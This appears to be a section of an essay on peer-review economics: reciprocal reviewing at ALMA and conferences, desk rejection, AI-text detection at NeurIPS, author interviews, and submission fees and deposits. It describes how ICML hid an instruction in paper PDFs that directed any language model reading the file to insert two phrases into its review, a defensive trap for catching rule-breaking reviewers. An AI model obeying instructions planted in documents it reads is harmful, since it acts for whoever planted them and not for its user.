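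ARR tried something similar. From July 2025, authors could ask to be excused from reviewing if they lacked the expertise, but not because they were on sabbatical, changing jobs or running a department. The 2026 policy ended that exemption. Authors who feel unqualified can now find somebody else to support their paper.

The best-known evidence about unwilling reviewers comes from ICML 2026, where chairs desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because their authors had used language models while reviewing under a policy that banned them. ICML had two reviewing policies and assigned this one only to people who had chosen it or said they would accept either. To detect violations, the chairs hid an instruction in each paper's PDF, telling any language model that read the file to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so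 a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance, and a person checked every match.

In the corrected version of ICML's announcement, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report that 506 people wrote 795 reviews that broke the ban, about 1% of all reviews. Of those people, 398 were the designated reviewers for papers still under consideration, and ICML rejected the 497 papers that had named them. The other 108 were not the designated reviewer for any active paper, so they had no paper to lose under this penalty. The original post had wrongly linked the 497 papers to all 506 people.

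These numbers show that some reviewers break a promise even when their own paper is at stake. We can't tell from them whether compulsory reviewers are worse than volunteers, because ICML did not publish how many reviewers of each kind worked under the ban. The chairs made no judgment about the quality of the flagged reviews. More reviewers may have broken the rule, since the trap caught only people who gave a model the PDF and left both phrases in the text.

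Punishment also used up reviewing capacity. ICML deleted the offending reviews, and area chairs sometimes had to find replacements. Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews. The chairs also expected some punished authors to stop responding about the papers they were still reviewing.

The penalty also falls on co-authors. Suppose a researcher has ten papers and a 5% chance of failing in their duty. On average they lose half a paper, but usually they lose none and occasionally they lose all ten, and their co-authors lose those papers too. Xing and Brian counted 899 papers at ICLR 2026 whose only qualified author had at least three submissions, so their teams could not have nominated anyone else. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Which Coauthor Should I Nominate in My 99 ICLR Submissions?*, worked out how teams can choose nominees to keep this risk low, including by limiting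 how many papers rely on the same person. Xing and Brian propose allowing authors who miss reviews fewer submissions the following year, which would spare this year's co-authors.

### Telescope time

Astronomers have much better evidence on whether compulsory reviewers do the job well. In *Telescope Time Without Tears*, Merrifield and Saari (2009) proposed that everyone who applies for observing time should rank a few of the other applications. They expected this to discourage people from submitting extra applications just to improve their odds, because each one would bring another batch to review.

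ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile, began having applicants review each other's proposals in 2021, for most proposals at first and for nearly all of them a year later. The leader of each proposal names a team member, who ranks ten other proposals and comments on them. If that person doesn't submit the reviews, ALMA automatically rejects the team's proposal. Each proposal needs ten reviews and its team supplies ten, so the supply of reviews matches the demand.

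Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, compared five rounds under this system with eight under the old panels. In 2019, 158 panellists wrote 10,702 reviews, about 68 each. In 2025, 1,106 people wrote 15,931, about 14 each. Reciprocal reviewing spread the work among more people, but the total number of reviews rose by about half. ALMA did, however, no longer have to fly panels to meetings.

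The rankings changed little. Two reviewers comparing the same two proposals agreed on which was better 56% to 57% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Panellists had agreed no more often before their meetings, but discussion then raised their agreement to between 63% and 71%, and the new system has no discussion. ALMA also began hiding applicants' identities from reviewers in 2021, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the duty to review.

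In 2025, reviewers rated a sample of one another's comments without seeing who wrote them or the scores that went with them. They judged 54% to be high quality, 36% adequate and 10% low quality. The raters were volunteers and somewhat keener than average, but the figures are respectable for a system in which everyone has to take part. With ten reviews per proposal, a 10% rate still means about 65% of applicants get at least one low-quality review.

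Smaller trials had similar results. Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning*, found that reciprocal reviewing at the European Southern Observatory was statistically the same as a traditional panel. The Gemini Observatory ran a small voluntary trial in 2014, and *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) reports some correlation between the trial's grades and the regular committee's. The applicants whom the committee rated highest did not take part, and one person declined because they expected to get telescope time anyway. If reviewing is optional, the people with the strongest proposals have the least reason to do it.

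It is hard to tell whether the duty discouraged weak proposals at ALMA. Submissions stayed at around 1,600 to 1,700 a round, but growth had already levelled off before 2021. ALMA can also find reviewers more easily than ICLR, because nearly every team that wants time on a specialised telescope includes someone who can judge other requests for it.

### Marking down rivals

A reviewer who is also a competitor can gain by giving others bad marks. The temptation shrinks as the pool grows. In a group of 25 grant applicants who each review seven proposals, a reviewer ranks 29% of their rivals. At ALMA the share is well under 1%, and at a conference with 40,000 papers it is close to zero. A motive can remain even in a large pool, because venues try to match papers to experts, so a reviewer may well receive the paper that competes most directly with their own.

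The US National Science Foundation (NSF) faced the small-pool version of this problem in a 2013 grant pilot. *Simulation Study on a New Peer Review Approach* (2018) describes groups of 25 to 40 applicants, in which each applicant reviewed seven proposals. Applicants who didn't complete their reviews lost the chance of a grant, and the NSF rewarded careful reviewing with a bonus. *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2013) explains how it worked.

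Each applicant ranks seven proposals, and the top one gets six points, the next five, and so on down to zero. The points from all reviewers produce an overall ranking. The NSF then compares each reviewer's list with the order of the same seven proposals in the overall ranking, and adds up the differences in position to get *Q*. A perfect match gives *Q* = 0, and a completely reversed list gives the maximum, 24. The reviewer's own proposal receives a bonus of

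*B* = 2*a* × (24 − *Q*) / 24

where *a* is the average gap in score between neighbouring proposals. A perfect match is therefore worth about two places in the ranking. Someone who swaps two neighbouring proposals has *Q* = 2 and still gains about 1.8 places, while someone who turns the list upside down to sink the best rivals gains nothing.

Naghizadeh and Liu studied the design before the pilot ran, using mathematics and simulation. The bonus could deter an applicant near the funding line from reversing their ranking, but it was too small to stop collusion, and even two applicants working together could do significant harm. The bonus also gave reviewers a reason to guess what others would think. An applicant who believes a risky proposal is brilliant, but expects the group to dislike it, gets a larger bonus by ranking it low. Even with honest reviewers, proposals that divided opinion did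 worse, and among equally divisive ones the weaker had an unfair advantage.

A conference could adopt the bonus, but that would reward reviewers for agreeing. Disagreement sometimes helps an area chair, for example when one reviewer has noticed an error that the others missed.

### Newcomers

Duties based on past publications are hardest on people who haven't published. A student without a well-connected supervisor can submit only one paper to ICLR, and at ARR the student must find a qualified supporter or rely on luck. ICLR's chairs acknowledge that the limit also applies to established researchers from other fields.

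ARR replies that unsupported papers had already overloaded everyone else, and that more volunteers would mean more places in the lottery. It has also widened its criteria for reviewers, and has proposed mentors for newcomers and a way for people who have helped others review to qualify as reviewers.

ALMA's experience suggests that venues could go further. ALMA lets students review, and *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer and Corvillón, 2022) found that applicants rated the comments of students and senior researchers similarly. The blind ratings from 2025 showed the same. Kerzendorf and colleagues, however, found that seniority and expertise affected review quality at the European Southern Observatory. A student on an ALMA team also belongs to a group that knows the field, which may not be true of an unknown author with no publications. Still, a venue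 short of reviewers could test newcomers on a few reviews before ruling them out.

### Credits for reviews

In 2010 the ecologists Jeremy Fox and Owen Petchey proposed "PubCreds", a currency that researchers would earn by reviewing and spend on submitting papers. Each review would earn one credit and each submission would require three, so if a paper received three reviews, the credits spent on submitting it would equal the credits its reviewers earned.

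Credits would fix several faults in the conference rules. Every paper would require the same number of credits, including an author's twentieth. People could review in a quiet month and submit later, or review for one journal and use the credit at another. Adding a famous coauthor would not let anyone submit more papers unless that coauthor contributed credits. *Want Better ML Reviews?* also proposes credits for machine learning, to replace begging or forcing people to review.

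Newcomers would still need a way to earn their first credits, and editors rarely invite people they have never heard of. Hasty reviews would also earn as much credit as careful ones unless somebody checked the reviews. Area chairs are best placed to do that, but at ARR they already had twelve papers each.

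## When does rejection without full review save attention?

Rejection without full review saves attention when the first look is quick and enough papers fail it. Desk rejection easily meets that condition at several venues, one of which now rejects about half of its submissions this way. But it mostly catches careless papers, and a polished paper with a deep flaw still goes on to full review.

### The screening calculation

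Desk rejection is a cheap test placed before an expensive one. Let *s* be the time it takes to screen a paper, *r* the time a full review takes from everyone involved, and *q* the share of papers that fail the screen. Every paper takes *s*, and those that pass also take *r*, so the average time per paper is

*s* + (1 − *q*) × *r*

This is less than *r*, the time without screening, when *s* < *q* × *r*.

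Suppose a full review takes 12 hours (four reviewers at three hours each), and an editor first spends half an hour on each paper and rejects one in four. The average time per paper falls from 12 hours to 0.5 + 0.75 × 12 = 9.5 hours. The editor would need to reject only about one paper in 24 for this screening to save as much time as it takes.

By this measure, though, rejecting a quarter of the papers at random would work even better. It takes no screening time, so the average falls to 9 hours, but the venue loses a quarter of its good papers. The calculation therefore needs a term for good papers lost. If the screen wrongly rejects a share *f* of all papers, and the venue considers each loss as bad as wasting *L* hours, screening is worthwhile when

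*s* + *f* × *L* < *q* × *r*

In the example, screening saves 2.5 hours a paper. If the editor mistakenly rejects one good paper for every 100 submitted, screening is still worthwhile as long as the loss of a good paper, *L*, is no worse than wasting 250 hours of reviewing. Nobody can measure *L* precisely. A paper may represent months of work, but its authors can usually submit it elsewhere.

Some desk rejections don't depend on a paper's quality. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes a journal that turned a paper away because it had more submissions than it could review. Conferences also desk-reject papers that exceed an author's submission cap, a practice Li and colleagues studied. At ICML, Agarwal and colleagues desk-rejected papers to punish authors who had broken the rules on AI use when reviewing.

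Speed also matters, because the saving disappears once reviewers have started work. Puerto complains in *We Need to Desk Reject More and Faster* of hearing nothing for five days after reporting clear grounds for rejecting two papers at an ACL venue, while other papers waited for reviewers.

### What an editor sees in fifteen minutes

*Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (TACL), a language-processing journal, desk-rejects up to two thirds of its submissions in some months. Reiter (2026), a TACL editor, explains in *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* that an editor who doubts a paper's content looks at it for 10 to 15 minutes, and that a second editor checks every rejection except those for formatting. If a full review at TACL also took twelve hours, and each editor spent fifteen minutes on a paper, desk-rejecting two thirds of submissions would cut the average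 to about four and a half hours a paper.

The most common reason for rejecting a paper without full review is a breach of the format rules, which takes little judgment to spot. In an extreme case, TACL received a 40-page Word document that had nothing to do with language processing. Reiter assumes that its author had an AI agent send it to many journals. Editors also reject papers they can't understand after 10 to 15 minutes, and Reiter finds that many AI-written papers fail this test because their sentences don't form a coherent account.

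Rejections for weak content are more controversial. Reiter has seen with his own submissions that unusual papers, such as interdisciplinary ones or those with a radically different approach, are more likely to fail a quick look than incremental ones, although the unusual papers may be more useful. If he is right, even a small *f* could do serious harm, because the good papers lost would include some of the most valuable.

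### The NeurIPS position paper track

NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field. In 2026 the track's rules required people to write the papers themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. The chairs checked all 969 submissions with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. They desk-rejected 178 papers (18.4%). For another 123, they asked the authors to show that people had done the substantial work (NeurIPS, 2026).

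Pangram divides a paper into passages and estimates the probability that each contains AI-written text. The paper's score is the percentage of passages above a threshold. The chairs checked the detector in several ways:

- **Older papers.** They ran it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, which came out before ChatGPT. None scored 50% or more.
- **Shorter passages.** A long passage can trigger the detector even if AI wrote only part of it, so the chairs cut the length from about 300 words to about 100. The share of submissions scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The stricter setting also missed more: of ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, only seven scored that high.
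- **Different uses of AI.** They had a language model edit or rewrite ten passages by human authors. Pangram flagged the uses that clearly broke the rules but none of the permitted ones, such as proofreading.

These checks suggest that few of the 178 papers were free of AI writing, though ten passages is a small test. The chairs also used other evidence when a score was less extreme.

| Pangram score | Other evidence | Outcome | Papers |
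|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had another desk-rejected paper, or several sole-authored submissions | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | Authors denied using AI or left out the declaration | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Rejected unless the authors gave evidence | 123 |

One rejected researcher objected that the detector was proprietary and uncalibrated. PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector* reports that the researcher ran it on papers by the track's chairs and got scores between 24% and 69%. These are all below the 80% needed for rejection without other evidence, but a score of 69% would have been enough to reject an author who truthfully declared that they had not used AI.

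A deeper objection is that a paper can be worth reading even if an AI wrote the text. Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, a post on a statistics blog, supposes that 40% of authors let AI do most of their thinking and writing, while another 20% have their own ideas and let AI write them up. A perfect detector flags both groups, so two thirds of the flagged papers come from the first group. If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting through an unacceptable one, rejecting every flagged paper is worthwhile only when the first group's share is above two thirds, so this case is exactly at the threshold. If the second group made up 25% of authors instead, the first group's share would fall to 62%, and the chairs would need more evidence than the flag to reject a paper.

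Jessica made up those percentages, and the track's rules banned both kinds of paper. Still, the example shows that a detector can be right about who wrote a paper and be a poor guide to whether it deserves a review. Authors may also put effort into fooling the detector instead of into research. Jessica thinks the flood of questionable papers is the bigger danger for now.

The chairs replied that they often can't tell careful users of AI from careless ones, and that the research community shouldn't have to bear the burden of making finer distinctions. Authors who wanted to appeal had to supply a version history showing that they had developed the substance before AI edited the text. This requirement moves most of the work of screening from the judges to the arguers, although the chairs still have to read the evidence.

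### Ten papers headed for rejection

At the journal TMLR, desk rejections rose from about 6% of submissions in 2023 to about 53% in 2026. In August 2026 Shah, one of its editors-in-chief, tested whether these decisions were sound by choosing ten papers headed for desk rejection and inviting their authors to talk. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) reports that one author withdrew the paper, another was too busy, and a third missed the meeting, so Shah spoke to the other seven papers' authors.

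He asked basic questions about the problem, the notation and the claimed results, and then more technical ones. For three papers, all with a single author, the author couldn't answer the basic questions. For three others, the authors could explain the general idea but struggled with the details. Only one paper's author answered everything. Two of those who had failed the basic questions later emailed written answers, which Pangram rated as entirely AI-written.

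TMLR rejected all ten papers, and Shah became more confident in the process. But he chose the papers informally, and even if he had chosen them at random, finding no mistakes in ten would be compatible with up to about a quarter of desk rejections being wrong. Shah also couldn't learn from the talks how many bad papers the editors had let through.

Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, about three hours each, which is as long as one of the four reviewers spends on a paper in the example above. If screening a paper takes three hours (*s*) and reviewing it in full takes twelve (*r*), a screen has to reject more than a quarter of papers to save any time. TMLR's rejection rate is well above that, but editors had already picked out these papers with a much quicker look.

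From January 2027, TMLR will require some authors to take an automated interview before their papers can go to full review (TMLR, *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research*, 2026). *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) introduces the system and reports a test of a prototype on 31 researchers. Each had 15 minutes to answer eight questions about a paper of their own, and the same for an unfamiliar paper. A randomly chosen result for a researcher's own paper was higher than a randomly chosen result for an unfamiliar paper about 90% of the time.

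That is good separation, but any pass mark would still lead to mistakes. 机器之心 reports that the lowest error rate was about 20%, which could mean failing one genuine author in five. Payan and colleagues warn that a wrong answer may come from an ambiguous question or concern a co-author's part of the work, and that failing should not by itself count as breaking a submission policy. It is also unclear how well someone could do by studying an AI-written paper before the interview. One participant had an AI explain the unfamiliar paper from start to finish and still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own paper, but that is only one person.

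### Two-stage review

Some conferences replace the quick look with a few proper reviews. At AAAI 2021, each of 7,133 papers first received two reviews. If both reviewers were confident and recommended rejection, the chairs rejected the paper. The other papers were due to receive two more reviews each. Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues (2022) report in *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* that 2,615 papers (37%) were eliminated in the first stage.

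The earlier calculation changes here because papers that survive the screen keep their first two reviews. The screen adds no work for them, so any early rejection saves reviews. On this plan, AAAI needed about 23,300 reviews, compared with 28,500 if every paper had received four. Its earlier practice of three reviews per paper would have needed only 21,400, so the conference was using the saving to review the remaining papers more thoroughly. That makes sense because reviewers disagree most about papers near the cutoff. This "messy middle" made up 45% of submissions at NeurIPS in 2015 and 30% in 2016, according to *Near-Optimal Reviewer Splitting in Two-Phase Paper Reviewing and Conference Experiment Design* (2021).

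AAAI also has an unusually good estimate of how many papers it rejected early but would have accepted after full review. When a paper's first reviews were missing or the reviewers were unsure, the chairs sent it to the second stage whatever its scores. Leyton-Brown and colleagues looked at pairs of reviews for these papers that would have led to an early rejection, and checked whether the conference had accepted the paper. They estimate that a paper rejected in the first stage would have had a 2.9% chance of eventual acceptance, which comes to about 76 papers, or 1% of all submissions. The papers used for the estimate may differ from the rest, and acceptance by the same committee doesn't prove that a paper was good.

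IJCAI, another general AI conference, tried a quicker method in 2020, letting area chairs reject papers after a brief look. Leyton-Brown and colleagues objected that area chairs may not form a firm opinion that fast, and that authors get little explanation. NeurIPS received a similar complaint that year after desk-rejecting about 11% of submissions, and Yuan (2020) reports a proposal to require written explanations. IJCAI adopted two-stage review in 2022.

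AAAI has since put more work into the first stage. In 2026 it added an AI-generated review, without a rating, to the two human ones. Its 2027 rules assign three reviewers at the start and up to five in total (AAAI, 2026). Authors whose papers are rejected in the first stage can't reply, so they can't correct a reviewer's factual mistake.

### Flaws that a quick look misses

Only one TMLR author answered all of Shah's questions, and that author's paper had a major error in one of its main conclusions. Shah found the error by reading the paper, so an interview alone would have let the paper through. The author agreed that the error was there, and TMLR invited a corrected version, which it did not do for the other nine. Payan and colleagues acknowledge that understanding a paper doesn't make it correct, and that a knowledgeable author can still fabricate data.

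Summaries have the same weakness. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a system in which an AI first turns back papers that aren't ready, other authors rank short summaries of the rest, and only the top 300 of every 1,000 submissions get full reviews. The simulated system used a little over half of today's expert hours and chose better papers. But they warn that an unsound paper can rank well on its summary, leaving only the AI check or a full review to stop it. Their simulation can't measure this risk, because it assumes that a summary reveals a paper's quality as well as the full text does.

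Visible faults are also the easiest for authors to fix. Before submitting, they can use AI tools to correct the formatting, look up every reference and smooth the prose. If that cut the share of papers failing the editor's half-hour look from 25% to 4%, the look would take slightly more time than it saved. Some of the papers that now passed would be better, but those with deep flaws would each take twelve hours to review, and reviewers might still miss the flaws. The builder's kitchen estimate would pass the editor's look because its four hundred lines are tidy and add up correctly, and reviewers couldn't tell which line was wrong either.

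## Do fees and deposits deter weak arguments more than strong ones?

Fees and deposits deter weak arguments more than strong ones if judges can tell the two apart and the charge matters about equally to everyone who pays it. A deposit can keep out the same people as a fee while costing strong arguers much less. In practice, judges make mistakes, authors overrate their own work, and some authors' employers pay for them. After IJCAI started charging for some papers in 2026, a larger share of its papers came from authors with only one submission, but total submissions still seem to have risen.

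### Two thresholds

Suppose a venue will accept an author's paper with probability *p*. Acceptance is worth *V* to the author, preparing the submission costs *c*, and the venue charges a fee *F* that it always keeps. Submitting is worthwhile when

*pV* − *c* − *F* > 0, which means *p* > (*c* + *F*) / *V*

If the venue instead takes a deposit *D* and returns it on acceptance, the author loses *D* with probability 1 − *p*. Submitting is then worthwhile when

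*pV* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*D* > 0, which means *p* > (*c* + *D*) / (*V* + *D*)

Suppose acceptance is worth $1,000 to an author and a paper costs $20 to prepare. Without a charge, the author should submit any paper with more than a 2% chance of acceptance. A $100 fee raises that threshold to 12%, and so does a deposit of about $114 that is refunded only if the paper is accepted. Both charges deter the same authors, but those who still submit can expect to pay less under the deposit.

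| Chance of acceptance | Expected payment with a $100 fee | Expected payment with a $114 deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 | $108 |
| 12% | $100 | $100 |
| 60% | $100 | $45 |
| 90% | $100 | $11 |

The deposit also gives authors slightly more reason to improve a paper before submitting it, because raising the chance of acceptance by ten percentage points is worth $100 under the fee and $111 under the deposit. However, the venue makes money by rejecting papers, which could tempt it to reject borderline ones. Economists have suggested a similar scheme for journals. *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* (2025) credits two earlier papers with the idea of refunding the submission fee when a paper is accepted.

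Charging only successful authors hardly deters anyone. Many open-access journals charge for publication, and if that charge were $100 in the example, the threshold would be 20/900, or 2.2%. Fourie (2026) makes this point in *The Price of Submission* and also warns about refunds after desk rejection. With refunds, authors expect to pay less if they think desk rejection is more likely, so those with the weakest papers may expect to pay the least.

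AI writing tools lower the threshold in this formula by reducing the work of preparing a paper. If a paper used to take $300 worth of the author's time, the threshold was 30% without any fee. If it now takes $20 worth, the threshold is 2%. A $280 fee would bring it back to 30%, but authors would pay that $280 in money instead of work.

Authors also differ in how much they gain from acceptance. Someone who needs one more publication to keep their job might value it at $5,000, and a $100 fee would then deter them only if their chance of acceptance is below 2.4%. Fourie notes that a fee selects the papers whose authors most want to try, which aren't necessarily the best papers.

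### Judges who make mistakes

Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Honest signaling in academic publishing*, worked out when a cost separates strong papers from weak ones. They used signalling theory, which biologists and economists developed to explain why anyone tells the truth when lying would pay. In their model, a scientist can try a high-ranking journal first or go straight to a lower-ranking one that accepts everything. Publication is worth *B* in the first and *b* in the second, and the high-ranking journal accepts strong papers with probability *Pₕ* and weak ones with probability *Pₗ*. A total submission cost *C* keeps out only the weak papers when

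*Pₕ*(*B* − *b*) > *C* > *Pₗ*(*B* − *b*)

Suppose publishing in the better of two journals is worth $1,000 more to an author. If that journal accepts 60% of strong papers and 5% of weak ones, any submission cost between $50 and $600 deters the weak papers but not the strong ones. If its reviewers are less reliable and accept 35% and 25%, the cost has to be between $250 and $350, and an editor who doesn't know the acceptance rates could easily miss that range. If the two rates are equal, no cost works, because any amount worth paying for a strong paper is also worth paying for a weak one.

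That last case includes obfuscated arguments. The builder with the four-hundred-line kitchen estimate may know the total is too low, but can safely put down a large deposit on the estimate if nobody can find the faulty line.

Authors also misjudge their papers, and they decide whether to submit based on the chance of acceptance they think they have. Leslie (2004), in *Is the slowdown in academic publishing necessary?*, treated the difference between an author's opinion of a paper and the editors' as noise, and showed that the effect of submission costs on quality depends on the size of this noise. The difference can be very large. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, cites a survey at a major computer science conference where the median author predicted a 70% chance of acceptance, while the conference accepted about 25% of papers.

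In the example above, an author who believes in a 70% chance would pay a fee of up to $680. A deposit doesn't solve this. The author expects to lose $34 of the $114 deposit. If the true chance is 25%, the average loss is $85, but the author finds that out only after reviewers have read the paper.

A submission cap requires less of authors, who only have to know which of their papers is best. Lawford notes that at ICML, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than review scores did.

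### Waiting as a price

Most journals have long made authors wait for a decision, which can deter submissions as a fee would. Leslie (2005), in *Are delays in academic publishing necessary?*, pointed out that if submitting took no time or money, the best strategy would be to start with the most prestigious journal and work down until one accepted the paper. Months of waiting discourage this. Azar (2005), in *The Review Process in Economics*, argued that the delay was the main burden of submitting, and that faster decisions would bring good journals many more weak papers.

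Azar estimated in *The Academic Review Process* that a journal that cut its response time from four months to two would have to raise its fee from $50 to about $375 to keep the number and quality of submissions the same.

Azar also proposed sending acceptances immediately and delaying rejections. The delay would work like a deposit, except that rejected authors would lose time instead of money. Authors who heard nothing would soon guess the result, so the journal would have to forbid them to withdraw the paper. The delay would also punish authors whose good papers reviewers had wrongly rejected.

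Tiokhin and colleagues studied the general case, in which a rejected paper loses some value *r* before its author can publish it elsewhere. The author should then try the better journal only if the chance of acceptance is above

(*C* + *r*) / (*B* − *b* + *r*)

This is the same as the deposit formula, with the lost value *r* as the deposit. That loss can deter weak submissions even when submitting is free. Public reviews, like delay, can reduce a rejected paper's value, so ICLR's practice of publishing authors' names on rejected papers may work as a small deposit of reputation.

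A submission fee is hardest on authors without funding, while a review delay is hardest on those who need a publication before their contract ends. *Submission Fees and Response Times in Academic Publishing* (Cotton, 2013) finds that when authors differ in their ability to pay and to wait, a journal gets the best papers by combining a moderate fee with a moderate delay.

### Authors with less money

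The thresholds so far assume that $100 means the same to everyone. Suppose instead that one author's university pays all charges, while another author has so little money that losing a dollar feels like losing five. The prize and the cost of preparation stay the same.

| Author | Lowest chance worth submitting, $100 fee | Lowest chance worth submitting, $114 deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Employer pays | 2% | 2% |
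| Pays, and can afford it | 12% | 12% |
| Pays, and feels each dollar as five | 52% | 38% |

With the fee, the first author submits a paper with a 5% chance of acceptance while the third holds back one with a 50% chance, so the fee partly sorts papers by wealth. The deposit distorts the decision less, because the poorer author expects to get it back half the time, but that author must first find $114 in cash. Fourie notes that a later refund doesn't help somebody who lacks the money today, whereas letting everyone pay later would help and needn't change the threshold. The venue would then have to collect money from authors whose papers it rejected, perhaps by refusing new submissions until they pay.

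Submission fees can add up to large sums. Azar puts an average paper's chance of acceptance at a top economics journal at about 9%, so at $400 a submission, its author would pay about $4,440 on average for one acceptance. Azar adds that many countries reward publication much less than the United States does, and that fees have little effect on authors whose institutions cover the fees. Leslie recommended banning institutions from doing so.

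Fee waivers help some authors who would struggle to pay. Of the 500 economics journals in Fourie's census, 88 offer waivers to authors in low-income countries and 18 have a student rate. Neither helps a poorly funded lecturer in a rich country, and Azar doubts that journals will ever ask for tax returns to check authors' incomes. Fourie also cites Oldford, Fiset and Armenakyan (2023), who found that fees narrow the choice of journals for accounting and finance researchers with fewer resources.

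*The Academic Review Process* also describes a group of economics journals that let authors either promise to review two other papers or pay $350. Authors who promised reviews owed $200 for each one they didn't deliver. Rich authors could still pay to avoid reviewing. *Want Better ML Reviews?* recommends its credits over money because a low fee deters nobody and a high one shuts out researchers without strong institutional support.

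### Fees compared with caps

Lawford asks whether a fee or a cap gives reviewers better papers when both produce the same amount of reviewing. In the model, each author has several drafts of varying value and can rank them correctly. If every author is equally sensitive to money, the fee does better, because an author with four excellent drafts can submit all four and an author with none submits nothing, whereas a cap of two would allow them two submissions each.

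Small differences in authors' sensitivity to the fee are enough to remove that advantage. With ten drafts per author and a cap of two, the cap selects better papers on average once the standard deviation of that sensitivity exceeds about 15% of its mean. This assumes that all authors do equally good work on average. The fee does better than this if the better authors are less sensitive to it.

The problem gets worse when drafts are easy to produce. Suppose every author has eight drafts, reviewers can handle an average of two per author, and half the authors feel the fee twice as strongly as the other half. Lawford's formulas imply that if the fee is high enough to cut submissions to that level, the less sensitive half submit four papers each and the others submit none. If the drafts' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average submitted paper is worth 0.75 under the fee and 0.83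 under a cap of two.

A venue can also combine submission caps with fees. *California Management Review* added a submission fee in September 2026 after finding that its caps weren't enough.

### Where the deterred papers go

Submission fees are common at leading economics journals. In July 2026, Fourie found that 113 of the 500 highest-ranked journals open to outside authors charged one, including 68% of the top fifty but only 2% of the bottom fifty. The median fee was $143.

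That pattern makes it easy for authors to avoid the fee by choosing a lower-ranked journal. If the paper gets the same number of reviews there, the fee only shifts work from one journal's reviewers to another's. In Fourie's example of a chain of up to five journals, a paper goes through an average of 1.94 submissions if half the authors give up after each rejection, and five if nobody gives up and every journal rejects it. Fees reduce the total work of reviewers only if authors stop sooner or move to journals that use fewer reviews. Fourie's data cover prices, not authors' reactions, so they can't show how often authors do either.

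Journals can also use fees to pay reviewers. If a journal charges $143 per submission, sends half its submissions out for review and gets three reports on each, it can afford about $95 a report. Azar cites evidence that paying even $35 for a prompt report made reviewers faster, except the slowest ones.

### IJCAI's $100 fee

IJCAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) introduced a $100 fee per submission for the 2026 conference, held jointly with its European counterpart, ECAI. A paper is exempt if none of its authors is on another submission. IJCAI also limited each author to eight papers.

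Under the exemption, a professor who submits one paper pays nothing, but submitting a second costs $200 because both papers then incur the fee. Each further paper adds only $100. As with caps, one author's submissions can affect co-authors. A student's only paper loses its exemption if the supervisor who co-wrote it has submitted another.

At the closing session, the programme chair said that 40% of submissions had been exempt, whereas only 25% would have met that condition in earlier years, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a report by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone. The most successful corresponding authors had four accepted papers each, while in the past eight or more had not been unusual.

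The total doesn't seem to have fallen. DFKI (2026), a German AI research centre, gives 6,342 full submissions for 2026, and MyHuiban, a conference listing site, gives 5,404 for 2025. The 2026 figure includes demonstrations and other side tracks, which the earlier one may not. Taken at face value, the two figures and the chair's percentages give a rough breakdown:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers meeting the exemption rule | about 1,350 | about 2,540 |
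| Other papers | about 4,050 | about 3,800 |
| All papers | 5,404 | 6,342 |

On these numbers, the papers subject to the fee fell by about 6% while total submissions grew by 17%. This is consistent with the fee deterring submissions, but there are other explanations. A professor with two papers could save $200 by taking their name off one, which would make both papers exempt without reducing the reviewers' work. Also, more than 60% of the submissions came from China, and Leiphone reports that the China Computer Federation, whose rankings influence academic promotions, had downgraded IJCAI. Leiphone suggests that this put off some authors who only wanted a top-ranked publication.

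None of these figures shows whether the fee removed weak papers in particular. IJCAI accepted 13.5% of submissions in 2026 and 19.3% in 2025, but a conference can change its acceptance rate for reasons unrelated to quality. A better test would compare reviewers' scores for exempt and charged papers before and after the change. IJCAI promised to assess the policy's results.

IJCAI gives the fee money to reviewers as registration discounts in three tiers and saves anything left over for reviewers at later conferences. Reviewers who don't attend can't use the discount. If every non-exempt paper paid, the fee raised about $380,000, enough to cover about 370 early registrations at the standard $1,030.

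*Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026), a position paper, recommends trying a small fee to deter automated agents from flooding conferences with papers. A thousand fake papers at $100 each would cost $100,000. IJCAI's exemption weakens this defence, because a paper under a new name is free if that name is on no other submission.

### Patent claims

Patent offices charge for the length of a single application. A patent application ends with numbered claims, each defining something the applicant wants exclusive rights to, and an examiner has to check them all. Since January 2025 the United States has charged $200 for every claim after the twentieth, and it charges more if over three claims stand on their own. The European Patent Office allows fifteen free claims. In 2024 it charged €275 for each claim from the sixteenth to the fiftieth and €685 for each one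 after that, so an application with 60 claims cost an extra €16,475.

Because the first claims are free, a patent application with few claims incurs no extra charge, and the European fee rises with the burden on examiners. The United States also gives small companies a 60% discount and the smallest applicants 80%. Many American applications contain exactly twenty claims, which suggests that applicants respond to the charge. But they presumably drop the claims with the least commercial value, which may not be the weakest in law. For a company with a valuable drug, €16,475 is trivial.

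A charge per claim also encourages applicants to put more into each one, so the US patent office counts a claim that refers back to four earlier claims as alternatives as four claims when it calculates the fee.

### Messages and bug reports

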